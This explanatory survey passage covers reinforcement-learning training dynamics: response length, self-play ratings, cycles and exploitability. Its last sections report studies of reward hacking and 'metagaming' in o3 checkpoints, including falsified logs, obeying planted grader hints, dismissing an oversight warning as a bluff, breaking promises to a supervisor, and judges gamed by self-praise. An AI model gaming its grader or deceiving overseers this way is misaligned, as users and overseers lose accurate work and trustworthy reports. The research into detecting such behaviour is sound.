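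| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 57.0 | 58.4 | 6,848 | 3,119 |
| 7 billion parameters | 71.6 | 72.1 | 5,249 | 3,149 |

The gain in average accuracy came from the science questions, while accuracy on each math benchmark fell by 1 to 3 points. The researchers also chose checkpoints for their short responses, as long as their accuracy was reasonable. The results still show that more than half of the smaller model's tokens contributed little to its scores.

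This training had no explicit length penalty. Responses got shorter because PPO's averaged loss favors short correct answers. GRPO produces a similar preference only while a group contains some failures. When the researchers trained with GRPO on eight problems until the model solved them all, the policy loss went to zero and progress stopped, so GRPO could not shorten correct answers any further.

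Wu and colleagues' method restores that pressure. When every response in a group is correct, it truncates any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, provided this removes at least 32 tokens. It then rescores the shortened response. If the response has lost its final answer, it now fails, so the group is no longer all correct and that response gets a large negative advantage.

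The truncation affected only about 0.5% of responses, but the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,293 tokens on MATH-500 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 3,658 tokens and 92.5% after ordinary training. The new training also capped responses at 8,000 tokens and added a targeted KL penalty and a different sampling scheme, so the truncation may not be the only cause of these improvements. Still, much of the original length was evidently unnecessary on problems the model could solve.

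### More reliable majorities, less reliable samples

Extra length can have benefits that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture, but longer responses aren't always more accurate. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with various length penalties to produce policies with different average response lengths. On many benchmarks, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. For example, a 4-billion-parameter base model reached 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens when trained without a length penalty.

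They then sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most frequent one was correct. This measure, which they call mode accuracy, kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy leveled off or fell. At the same time, a larger share of samples gave an answer other than the most frequent one.

A hypothetical problem shows how both can happen. Suppose a policy with short responses gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A policy with longer responses gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the same wrong answer 20% of the time, and many different wrong answers the remaining 40% of the time. Sampled accuracy is five percentage points lower with the longer responses, but the most frequent answer is now correct.

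The reward in these runs scores each response individually, so it doesn't favor a correct majority unless individual responses also become more accurate. When mode accuracy improves but sampled accuracy stays constant, the improvement is therefore a side effect, though a useful one for anyone who takes a majority vote. The comparison is between separately trained policies, not checkpoints from one run. It shows that policies with the same sampled accuracy can differ in mode accuracy, but not that a run on a plateau will keep improving in mode accuracy. On AIME 2025, two of the three models improved on both measures across the whole range of lengths.

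### Different methods at the same accuracy

A policy's way of working can also change while its response length stays the same. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a task whose answers can be checked exactly. Fixed rules allow or block a request with ten features, such as the tool involved and the target domain. A language model sees the request and the decision, but not the rules. It has to name a set of features that is enough to force the decision, with no unnecessary ones.

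The model can make up to 30 queries. A probe returns the decision an altered request would receive, and a check tests whether a proposed set of features is sufficient. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 148 successful episodes from stronger models, then trained it for 25 steps with reinforcement learning. The table compares its results on 64 held-out episodes before and after reinforcement learning.

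| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct answers | 53% | 56% |
| Probes per episode | 3.5 | 0 |
| Checks per episode | 25.5 | 30 |

Accuracy differed by two episodes out of 64, well within chance (p = 0.80). But the model stopped making exploratory probes and used its full budget on checks in every episode. Arunkumar and colleagues call this an inversion of strategy, which is somewhat too strong, since checks already made up 88% of the model's queries before this training, and the total rose only from 29 to 30.

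The change may come from the reward, which subtracts 0.005 for each probe and nothing for a check. Replacing 3.5 probes with checks therefore raises the reward by 0.0175, out of a maximum of 1. This incentive is weak but consistently favors checks. A second run from a separately trained starting model showed the same switch, although its accuracy collapsed to 6%. Repeating the runs without the probe penalty would show whether it caused the switch.

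Exact answers rose from 15 to 20 of the 24 examples that the researchers used to monitor training (63% to 83%), so this was not a reward plateau. The gain did not carry over to the 64 held-out episodes. Chance could explain part of the difference, and the training episodes also allowed only 15 queries instead of 30.

An earlier version of the reward is a better example of a nearly flat curve. Over 25 steps, reward rose by only 0.012, while exact answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of unnecessary features grew from 0.5 to 2.0. That reward gave 0.25 for a sufficient answer and another 0.25 for including relevant features, but only 0.20 for an exact answer. A model that couldn't reliably identify the relevant features could keep most of its score by adding extra ones. The checker made no mistakes, so the padding came from the reward's weighting.

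A third case had no reward pressure. The researchers started with a model that had learned from 2,000 examples of an exact algorithm and answered 92% of held-out episodes correctly. In all 21 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's four attempts at each training example received equal rewards, so the training never updated the model. It therefore could not improve the model's accuracy on the other 8% of held-out episodes.

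### Which changes are reward-seeking

A change in length is reward-seeking if the new length earns a higher score on the prompts that drive the change. Longer attempts at hard problems meet this condition when they succeed more often, as may have happened after the length cap increases in AceReason-Nemotron. Shorter responses meet it when long ones hit a cap or have their answers cut off. Learning to stop is reward-seeking under the strict format rule, and abandoning probes probably is under a reward that penalizes them.

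Dividing the loss by response length makes wrong answers longer as a side effect. The reward doesn't cause this, because long and short failures earn the same reward. The growth in response length on the four unsolved olympiad problems is another example of this side effect. An engineer can remove the pressure toward longer answers by changing the loss formula without changing the reward. Chen and colleagues warn against rewarding length directly, because that would make length a goal of training and could lead to reward hacking.

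Reward may drive longer reasoning on hard problems, and this habit can spill over to easy ones, where it brings no extra reward. Such spillover is the most likely explanation for any length inertia observed by Tang and colleagues that a changing mix of questions doesn't account for. The bias toward long failures can't be responsible, because their first-stage loss did not divide by response length.

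## Self-play, where the win rate stays flat while strength grows

In self-play, a policy trains against copies of itself, so every improvement also makes its opponent stronger. The reward curve can stay flat for a whole run while the policy goes from random moves to expert play.

### Why the win rate stays at one half

Take a two-player game in which one side's win is the other's loss. Count a draw as half a win and assign the sides at random. If W(a, b) is the expected score of policy a against policy b, the two scores add up to 1:

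W(a, b) + W(b, a) = 1

When both players are the same policy, this gives W(a, a) = 1/2, whether that policy is a beginner or a champion.

The reward can still put strong optimization pressure on the policy while the win rate stays flat, because each update treats the opponent as fixed. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim et al., 2026) shows that a game against a frozen opponent is an ordinary single-agent problem, with the opponent as part of the environment. Self-play keeps changing that environment by replacing the opponent.

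Suppose skill is a single number θ, and the chance of beating an opponent of skill φ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − φ)))

The gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p), as in the one-weight model of a policy facing a single prompt, where it shrank as the success rate approached 1. In self-play p stays at 1/2, so the gradient stays at its maximum of 0.25 however strong the policy becomes. In a real game, better play gets harder to find, but the win rate doesn't show when that happens.

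Small gains between checkpoints can compound into a large one while every checkpoint still scores 50% against itself. If each checkpoint beats the previous one 57% of the time, its odds of winning are about 4 to 3. If those odds multiply from one checkpoint to the next, then after twenty steps the latest checkpoint's odds of beating the first are (4/3)²⁰, or about 315 to 1, which is a win rate of 99.7%.

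The same flat curve can appear when a policy learns nothing. *PyTAG* (Balla, Long et al., 2024) trained policies to play tabletop games against pools of their own recent checkpoints. In most games, the self-play win rate stayed close to 50%. In Diamant, a treasure-hunting game, the policies' scores rose as they improved. In Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck, the policy showed no visible improvement against outside opponents. In tic-tac-toe, however, the self-play win rate fell almost to zero because the policy was improving and games between good players end in draws.

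### How researchers measure strength instead

The usual method is to save frozen checkpoints and play them against one another. Researchers then fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player i a rating ρᵢ and predicts

P(i beats j) = e^(ρᵢ) / (e^(ρᵢ) + e^(ρⱼ))

The fit finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Multiplying them by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts them to the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one for the higher-rated player. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) gives win rates of about 57% for a 50-point gap and 64% for a 100-point gap. The twenty steps in the example add up to 1,000 points.

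Small steps are hard to detect. Ding notes that a win rate near 50% over 200 games has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is as much as a 50-point Elo step would add to the win rate. A 10-point Elo step raises the win rate to only 51.4%, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 4,800 games.

A rating also depends on the opponents. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Elo scores are very sensitive to which players are in the pool, and that redundant or biased players can distort them. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program that used 100 searches per move. The same program earned a rating of 2,328 against one setting of the chess engine Stockfish and 2,456 against a stronger setting, and the 95% intervals for these two estimates don't overlap.

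Opponents from outside the run can help show whether a policy is improving, but only while the games remain competitive. In Balla and colleagues' experiments, the policy for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, soon beat all three outside opponents consistently. After that, games against them could show little further progress.

Researchers can also test whether a policy's skills transfer to other tasks. This can reveal abilities that don't affect the win rate, but a policy can get better at the game without getting better at the transfer tasks.

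### Strength gained in self-play

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play, is the best-known example. It used a tree search, guided by a neural network, to choose stronger moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learned to imitate the search and predict the winner. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a small improvement with each round of this process. The improvement came from the search instead of a policy gradient, but the best current version still played against itself, so its self-play win rate was 50% by construction.

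*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, tracked progress with matches between versions. A new checkpoint replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. After three days and 4.9 million self-play games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185. It beat AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 wins out of 100 that the rating gap predicts.

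Silver and colleagues also warn that self-play bias makes such ratings unrealistically high, so they included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals to calibrate the scale.

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go policy called QZero for five months on seven graphics processors, without search. They added up the latest network's win rates against each saved predecessor, measuring each rate over the last ten games between the two. The total rose in nearly a straight line, which they interpreted as steady improvement with no sign of saturation.

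The straight line is weaker evidence of continued improvement than it looks. If the pool of saved networks keeps growing, a policy that has stopped improving would still win about half its games against each new member, so the total would keep rising. A stalled run could produce a straight line with a gentler slope. Liu and Wang's other test is more convincing. QZero played against people on an online platform and settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur rank. This shows how well it played after five months, but not whether it was still improving.

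Ding's badminton simulation shows that a narrow pool of opponents can cause a plateau. For the first 3 million steps, the policy played mostly against six recent checkpoints, and its rating leveled off near the end of that period. Ding then compared continuing this way with switching to a broader pool, mostly checkpoints from throughout the policy's history. With the broader pool, the average rating over five random seeds kept rising until 5 to 6 million steps.

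This comparison works like the constraint-release test, with the opponent pool as the constraint. It suggests that the policy could still improve at 3 million steps, but that playing its recent opponents no longer improved it. Ding also used checkpoints from across training to calculate the ratings, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that kind of opponent.

Rho and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to box. After 70,000 updates, the final policy won more than 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint they tested. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points, so they conclude that training had not fully saturated. But the policy had trained against earlier checkpoints, so it may have learned to exploit weaknesses peculiar to them.

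Some of its skills were useful outside the game. People steered the robot through a maze by choosing among the motor skills it had learned from boxing, without training it further. They did the same with a four-legged robot that had learned sumo wrestling, and also used it to push a cube. The average success rate was at least 84% on each of the three tasks.

### Hide-and-seek

In Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earn 1 point at each time step when all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers earn the opposite. Nothing rewards either team for touching an object, but the teams developed a series of strategies and counterstrategies:

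| Training episodes (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

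The teams have different roles, so neither team's reward has to stay at a fixed level. A team's reward rises when it gains an advantage over the other, and apart from penalties for leaving the play area, the two rewards sum to zero. Baker and colleagues call reward an insufficient metric because it can't distinguish teams that are improving at the same rate from teams that have stagnated. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Elo ratings can show whether a policy is getting stronger than its predecessors, but not whether it has found a new strategy or refined an old one.

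Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. About 270 million episodes later, the seekers started riding boxes, exploiting a simulator quirk that lets agents move while standing on a box they are holding. This resembles the pattern described in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, except that an opponent rather than a designer blocked the easier route. A long period without new strategies therefore did not guarantee that the policy had stopped moving toward an unintended one.

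The number of stages also depended on the training setup. Only two stages appeared in the least varied version of the game, which had no walls and fixed starting positions. So when a run stops producing new strategies, the environment may have too little variety. However, Baker and colleagues think six stages is probably the limit for their full environment.

They also took a policy from each stage and fine-tuned it on five other tasks. On a task that required remembering a starting position, the last-stage policy did 20% better than the first-stage one. But the first-stage policy was by far the best at counting hidden boxes, an ability that later policies lost. The stage made little difference to scores on building tasks. A single measure of strength would miss these gains and losses.

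### When the rating is flat too

A policy's behavior can keep changing after its rating levels off, so a flat rating does not show that training has finished. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) found this in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, where they trained one policy to play both pursuer and evader in a simulated game of tag between humanoid robots. Its opponents came from a pool of up to 32 saved checkpoints and a passive opponent. The training program chose each opponent with a weight of (1 − p)², where p is the policy's win rate against it. An opponent that the policy beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This weighting keeps the games challenging, but it also makes the training win rate a poor measure of strength.

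Hogg and colleagues rated each checkpoint by having it play 4,096 games, split evenly among all earlier checkpoints, with roles assigned at random. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the results and set the untrained policy's rating to zero. The rating rose steeply for about 5,000 iterations and then stayed near 1,200 until the run ended, after more than 40,000 iterations.

The height of this plateau means little. Trained checkpoints beat the untrained policy every time, which would make the rating gap infinite, so Hogg and colleagues added one imaginary draw between each pair. If one checkpoint wins all 256 games against another, the added draw sets the gap implied by those games at 1,084 points. The flatness is more informative because it shows that later checkpoints were not consistently stronger than earlier ones.

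The win rates for each role vary more. The pursuer began winning more often against earlier evaders at about 19,000 iterations. The evader improved against earlier pursuers between 12,000 and 16,000 iterations and again between 39,000 and 43,000. Hogg and colleagues conclude that the two roles were trading advantages instead of settling into fixed behavior.

A single combined rating can hide such a tradeoff. Suppose a new checkpoint wins 10 percentage points more often as a pursuer and 10 points less often as an evader. If roles are assigned at random, its overall win rate does not change. Separate ratings for each role would show both changes.

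The evidence comes from a single training seed, so nobody knows whether the same shifts would appear in another run. All the games took place in simulation on flat ground, and the ratings compare the policy only with its own checkpoints. Hogg and colleagues describe lunging, dodging and diving but have no formal measure of agility. They also suspect some of the policy's unusual movements exploit errors in the simulated physics, but have not yet separated these from ordinary poor play.

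### Cycles

A policy can also keep finding ways to beat its recent opponents without getting stronger overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock can switch to always playing paper, then scissors, then rock again. It beats its previous version after each switch, but after three switches it is back where it started.

The twenty-step example assumed that odds multiply, which fails when strategies form a cycle. Suppose twenty strategies form a ring in which each beats the one before it 57% of the time. Ratings based only on successive matches would rise by 50 points at every step, so after a full circle the policy would appear 1,000 points stronger than an identical copy of itself. Playing the latest checkpoint directly against much older ones exposes this error.

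A simple model shows why the movement need not die out. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Against a copy of itself, rock's advantage is s − p, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. If each probability grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage, then

d(log r)/dt = s − p

d(log p)/dt = r − s

d(log s)/dt = p − r

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so the product r · p · s never changes. Unless the policy starts with equal probabilities, it circles around them forever. If the updates multiply the probabilities in discrete steps instead of changing them continuously, the product shrinks and the policy spirals outward toward playing one choice at a time.

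The reward causes all of this movement, so it is not random drift. But the policy never becomes harder to beat, and its average score against itself never changes.

Real games can contain partial cycles. Ding found that later badminton checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but some did badly against particular older styles. AlphaGo Zero's training, by contrast, showed no oscillations. The tag results are consistent with a cycle, but establishing one would require evidence that the policy returned to earlier strategies or that its checkpoints beat one another in a ring.

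Keeping old opponents in the training pool makes cycling less likely. If a pool contains rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, no choice has an advantage. Balla and colleagues note that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used a league of opponents with different objectives to reduce cycling. But a pool can only contain strategies that training has already found, so it offers no protection against a new one.

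### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how well the best possible opponent would do against a policy:

exploitability of π = (highest score any opponent can get against π) − 1/2

A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 0.5, because an opponent can play paper and win every game. If the policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half the games and draws a quarter, so it scores 0.625 and the policy's exploitability is 0.125. A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. All three policies score 0.5 against themselves.

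This makes exploitability a better stopping measure than a win rate or a rating. If it is zero, no opponent can beat the policy on average, including any modified version of the policy itself, so no change to the policy would earn more reward in self-play. A zero gradient is weaker evidence, because small changes may bring no benefit even when a very different opponent could win easily.

In large games, researchers can't test a policy against every opponent, but they can freeze it and train a new opponent to beat it. The new opponent's training is single-agent and needs its own stopping test. Its score gives a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better opponent may exist.

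Balla and colleagues' results show the value of this approach and its main weakness. In earlier work, they trained policies specifically to beat a simple program that tries each available move and picks the one with the best immediate score. They later tested self-play policies against the same program. The table shows win rates in two-player games.

| Game | Trained against the program | Trained by self-play |
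|---|---|---|
| Exploding Kittens | 77% | 49% |
| Love Letter | 52% | 22% |
| Stratego | 2% | 95% |

In the two card games, training against the program revealed weaknesses that the self-play policies did not exploit. In Exploding Kittens, the self-play result would have made the program look evenly matched. In Stratego, training directly against the program failed almost completely, even though the self-play policy beat it easily. A failed attempt to train an opponent is therefore poor evidence that a policy has no weaknesses. Several attempts with different methods and starting points would be better evidence.

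For the badminton, boxing and tag policies, the main evidence of strength is their results against saved checkpoints. An opponent trained specifically to beat these policies might find weaknesses that none of those checkpoints could exploit.

### A stopping rule from the SAI project

In practice, developers often use a simpler test. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a Go program trained on a small 9×9 board to predict the final margin of points instead of the winner. Each cycle consisted of 2,000 self-play games, a round of training and a 400-game match against the current best network. A new network had to win at least 55% of the games to replace it. The team decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles in a row, or 80,000 self-play games, without a replacement. It based this rule on its experience with SAI, its related open-source Go program.

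The rule is fairly sensitive to continuing improvement. A network that is 10 Elo points stronger than the current best has about an 8.5% chance of passing one match. If the games are independent, forty such networks would all fail only about 3% of the time. Forty failures therefore suggest that the new networks were less than 10 points stronger. The rule can also keep a stalled run going, because a network of equal strength passes about 2.5% of the time by luck.

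The run met the stopping condition after 1.4 million self-play games. Enlarging the network at about 900,000 games had brought no relevant improvement. But the final program was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, which was trained to predict the winner and had used a comparable number of games. The run was stuck, as the rule indicated, at a level far below what a different training objective could achieve.

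The size of that gap is uncertain. The sister program's best network won 98.5% of its games against a SAI network rated about 2,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. Under the Elo formula, those results imply a gap of about 1,020 points between the two SAI networks, but their ratings differ by about 1,500. Pasqualini and colleagues calculate that the weaker program would win less than one game in 5,000 against the strongest SAI, but that figure depends on the formula holding for very large gaps.

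They also point out that ratings based only on promotion matches are biased upward, because a lucky network is more likely to pass and its lucky score then enters the rating. This method gave a late network a rating of about 4,700, whereas the best one was rated at about 3,000 in matches against SAI networks.

The stopping rule is also weak because it compares each new network only with the current best. If strategies form a cycle in which each beats the one before it 57% of the time, new networks would keep passing the test and the run might never stop. Matches against much older networks would reveal the cycle, and a newly trained opponent could show whether the policy was becoming harder to beat.

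## Reward hacking and reasoning about the grader while measured behavior looks stable

Two policies can earn the same reward for different reasons. A coding policy might write correct programs to give users what they want, or to pass the tests it predicts a grader will run. The difference affects its score only where the grader rewards something that users don't want. Training can therefore make a policy more responsive to its grader with little effect on its reward or on ordinary measures of its behavior.

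### Metagaming in the training of o3

Researchers have studied this most closely in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI compared checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning that improved o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes. In one example, the model faced a programming task with no solution and considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

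On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training included no alignment environments, so reward on similar tests can't have caused the increase. The model never said this on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

Several other measures stayed about level. In a test called Log Falsification, the model records readings that exceed a limit and can avoid a penalty by falsifying them. Metagaming rose steadily on this test, but the reasoning didn't get longer, so having more chances to mention a grader can't explain the rise. The word counts in earlier sections don't rule out that explanation.

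In another test, the model privately answers a survey about possible upgrades to itself. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The model reasoned more and more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. The observed rate of successful reward hacking across all training environments stayed very low.

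The study is evidence that a policy's reasoning can change a lot while the usual behavioral measures hardly move. None of those measures is the reward, and the post includes no reward curve for this stretch of training. Average reward may well have been rising, since the run's purpose was to improve capabilities, so the study isn't evidence about a reward plateau.

Some of those measures were also near their limits. At the last of these checkpoints, the model acted in a misaligned way in 95.2% of Log Falsification samples. It did, however, search its environment for a grader more often as training continued.

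Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming helps a policy earn reward on many kinds of task. If guessing what the hidden tests check turns some failures into passes, the update reinforces guessing. The habit could then spread to tasks where it earns nothing, as longer reasoning may spread from hard problems to easy ones. The post doesn't test this account directly, but it shows that reasoning about evaluation depends on incentives. In one test, the model's talk of evaluation increased over training when the researchers told it that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but they saw no such increase when they told it that scoring below the threshold would.

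### A prompt with a visible reward

A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a simpler test in which the user's instruction conflicts with a hint, in stray metadata, that the grader rewards odd numbers. The gaming rate is the share of responses that follow the hint. Across several rewordings of the instruction, a late checkpoint from o3's capability training consistently had a higher gaming rate than either an early checkpoint or the released model.

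The model didn't follow the hint when the researchers renamed the reward field "cost" or "loss", but later checkpoints increasingly followed it when the name was "score" or "grade". This suggests that the model wasn't following the hint just because it was conspicuous. The late checkpoint also decoded and followed a hint written in brainfuck, a nearly unreadable programming language.

Clearer instructions did not fully stop the gaming. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. It also sometimes followed the hint after they warned that a person would read its reasoning whenever it broke the user's instructions. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

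The experiment shows a growing tendency to put an apparent score ahead of a request. How far this carries over to real graders is uncertain, because the model's only information about this grader comes from the prompt, and the model can discount any of it. The model may also interpret the hint as evidence of what the user really wants.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is a poor way to measure this. In one transcript, the model sided with the user because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. The paper presents a method that doesn't depend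 on the prompt.

They instead fine-tune the model on invented articles and textbooks that present a false claim as fact. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature f and that the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines the result as

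grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f)

Suppose f is a compact way to write loops in Python. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap. The comparison needs two copies because documents about a feature may make any model use it more.

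Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from o3's capability training. They averaged results across three coding-style choices and 14 coding evaluations, and found that the model increasingly favored the grader over users, developers and a fictional EU regulation. The gaps between pairs of the other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little, though they should have grown similarly if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

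They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 samples per condition.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

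In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting value, probably because they made honesty more prominent. In the late checkpoint, the documents about finishing the task barely changed the rate, so most of the gap between the two sets comes from the drop to 9% with the other set. The late checkpoint could therefore keep its promise, but did so mostly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

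Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 was, so the researchers checked their method on models whose training gave a better idea of how reward-seeking they were. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points. The gap was 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The team also trained three versions, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the authority it had learned to please.

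On tasks where the grader rewards what the developer wants, training doesn't favor following the grader over following the developer's intent, or the reverse. It can favor one only on tasks where what the grader rewards differs from what the developer wants, or where thinking about the grader makes success more likely. A reward curve averages over all of these tasks, so it can't show which way the policy is moving.

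### Disagreement about what the model wants

Metagaming is a loose concept. A language model receives only text and must infer who wrote it and what they want, so thinking about hidden tests may be part of understanding a task. The boundary of the task's "narrative" exists mainly in the mind of the scenario's author. A skeptic might add that the model isn't pursuing a goal and has only learned habits that were rewarded in training, such as obeying any field called "reward".

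Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede part of this. They describe metagaming as a broad category that isn't harmful in itself, and in some scenarios they couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training. They also found no sign of the malicious persona that some other models adopt after learning to misbehave. The skeptic's point about habits is harder to reconcile with the belief experiments. A fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader reverse, and the documents changed those beliefs without any cue in the prompt.

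People also disagree about how worrying the behavior is. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that only a model that wants reward in the current episode would take such obvious bait. A model with hidden long-term goals would avoid revealing itself over a trivial number, because developers can easily train such behavior away. The released o3 games the environment less often, and the commenter thinks this is mostly for the right reasons, because OpenAI probably didn't train it on prompts like this one.

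One of the post's authors replies that nobody can yet tell what kind of reward-seeker the model is. Capability training had given the model no reason to hide misbehavior, and a model with long-term goals might correctly judge that cheating in a toy test wouldn't lead to expensive retraining. The model's reasoning was also so convoluted that it supported almost any interpretation. The released model still reward-hacks, and its good behavior depends partly on noticing that it is in an alignment test.

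The author's case for uncertainty is convincing, because the same act fits both motives and the written reasoning doesn't show which one the model has. The definition from Højmark and colleagues doesn't settle this either, since it covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that uses reward to protect another goal. But the grader gap grows over training whichever motive is correct.

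### Dating reward hacking by the gap between two rewards

Becoming more sensitive to the grader is different from reward hacking, which requires an exploit that increases reward. The reward curve alone doesn't show when hacking begins, so researchers who want to pinpoint the start build environments with a known exploit.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for training in which a language model judges each response against a list of criteria. Real judges have hidden biases, such as a weakness for flattery. The researchers added a known bias with a second judge:

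proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the response has a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the proxy reward, and the researchers record the clean reward separately. The average gap between the two is half the share of responses that receive the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of responses receive it.

They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the smoothed gap reaches a set threshold and the feature appears in a minimum share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with the gap threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 and the minimum share between 15% and 30%, and used the most common result. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with four biases for each. Six of the eight runs led to hacking.

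| Dataset | What the biased judge rewards | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
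| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest. The last column gives the ratio of how common the feature was in good answers to how common it was in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Features with a low ratio tended to take longer to spread, perhaps because ordinary training was suppressing them. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on six runs.

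After hacking began, the proxy reward, which engineers normally watch, typically kept climbing while the clean reward leveled off or fell. These runs are therefore not examples of a plateau in training reward. They still show that a period without hacking doesn't prove a run is safe, because the two self-praise runs trained for more than 450 steps before hacking began. The researchers suspect that the two runs without hacking might also have found their exploits with more training.

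Hacking made the model perform worse on HealthBench. The original model scored 42.8. Training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1.

The gap between the rewards can expose an exploit that works equally well on new prompts. The ratio of held-out to training progress from Ghosh and colleagues would miss such an exploit. But engineers don't normally have a clean reward, and even in this study it comes from a language model with biases. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether automated monitors could identify when the hacking began from the training logs, without access to the clean reward.

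A monitor that judged three examples from each of 16 training steps, one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing it the proxy scores didn't help. A language-model agent that could compare early and late responses and run its own statistics found the hacking in all six. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one 82-step error in the format run, where hacking grew slowly. A closing sentence that praises the answer can look harmless in any one response and stands out only when it becomes much more common.

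### Half of all rollouts

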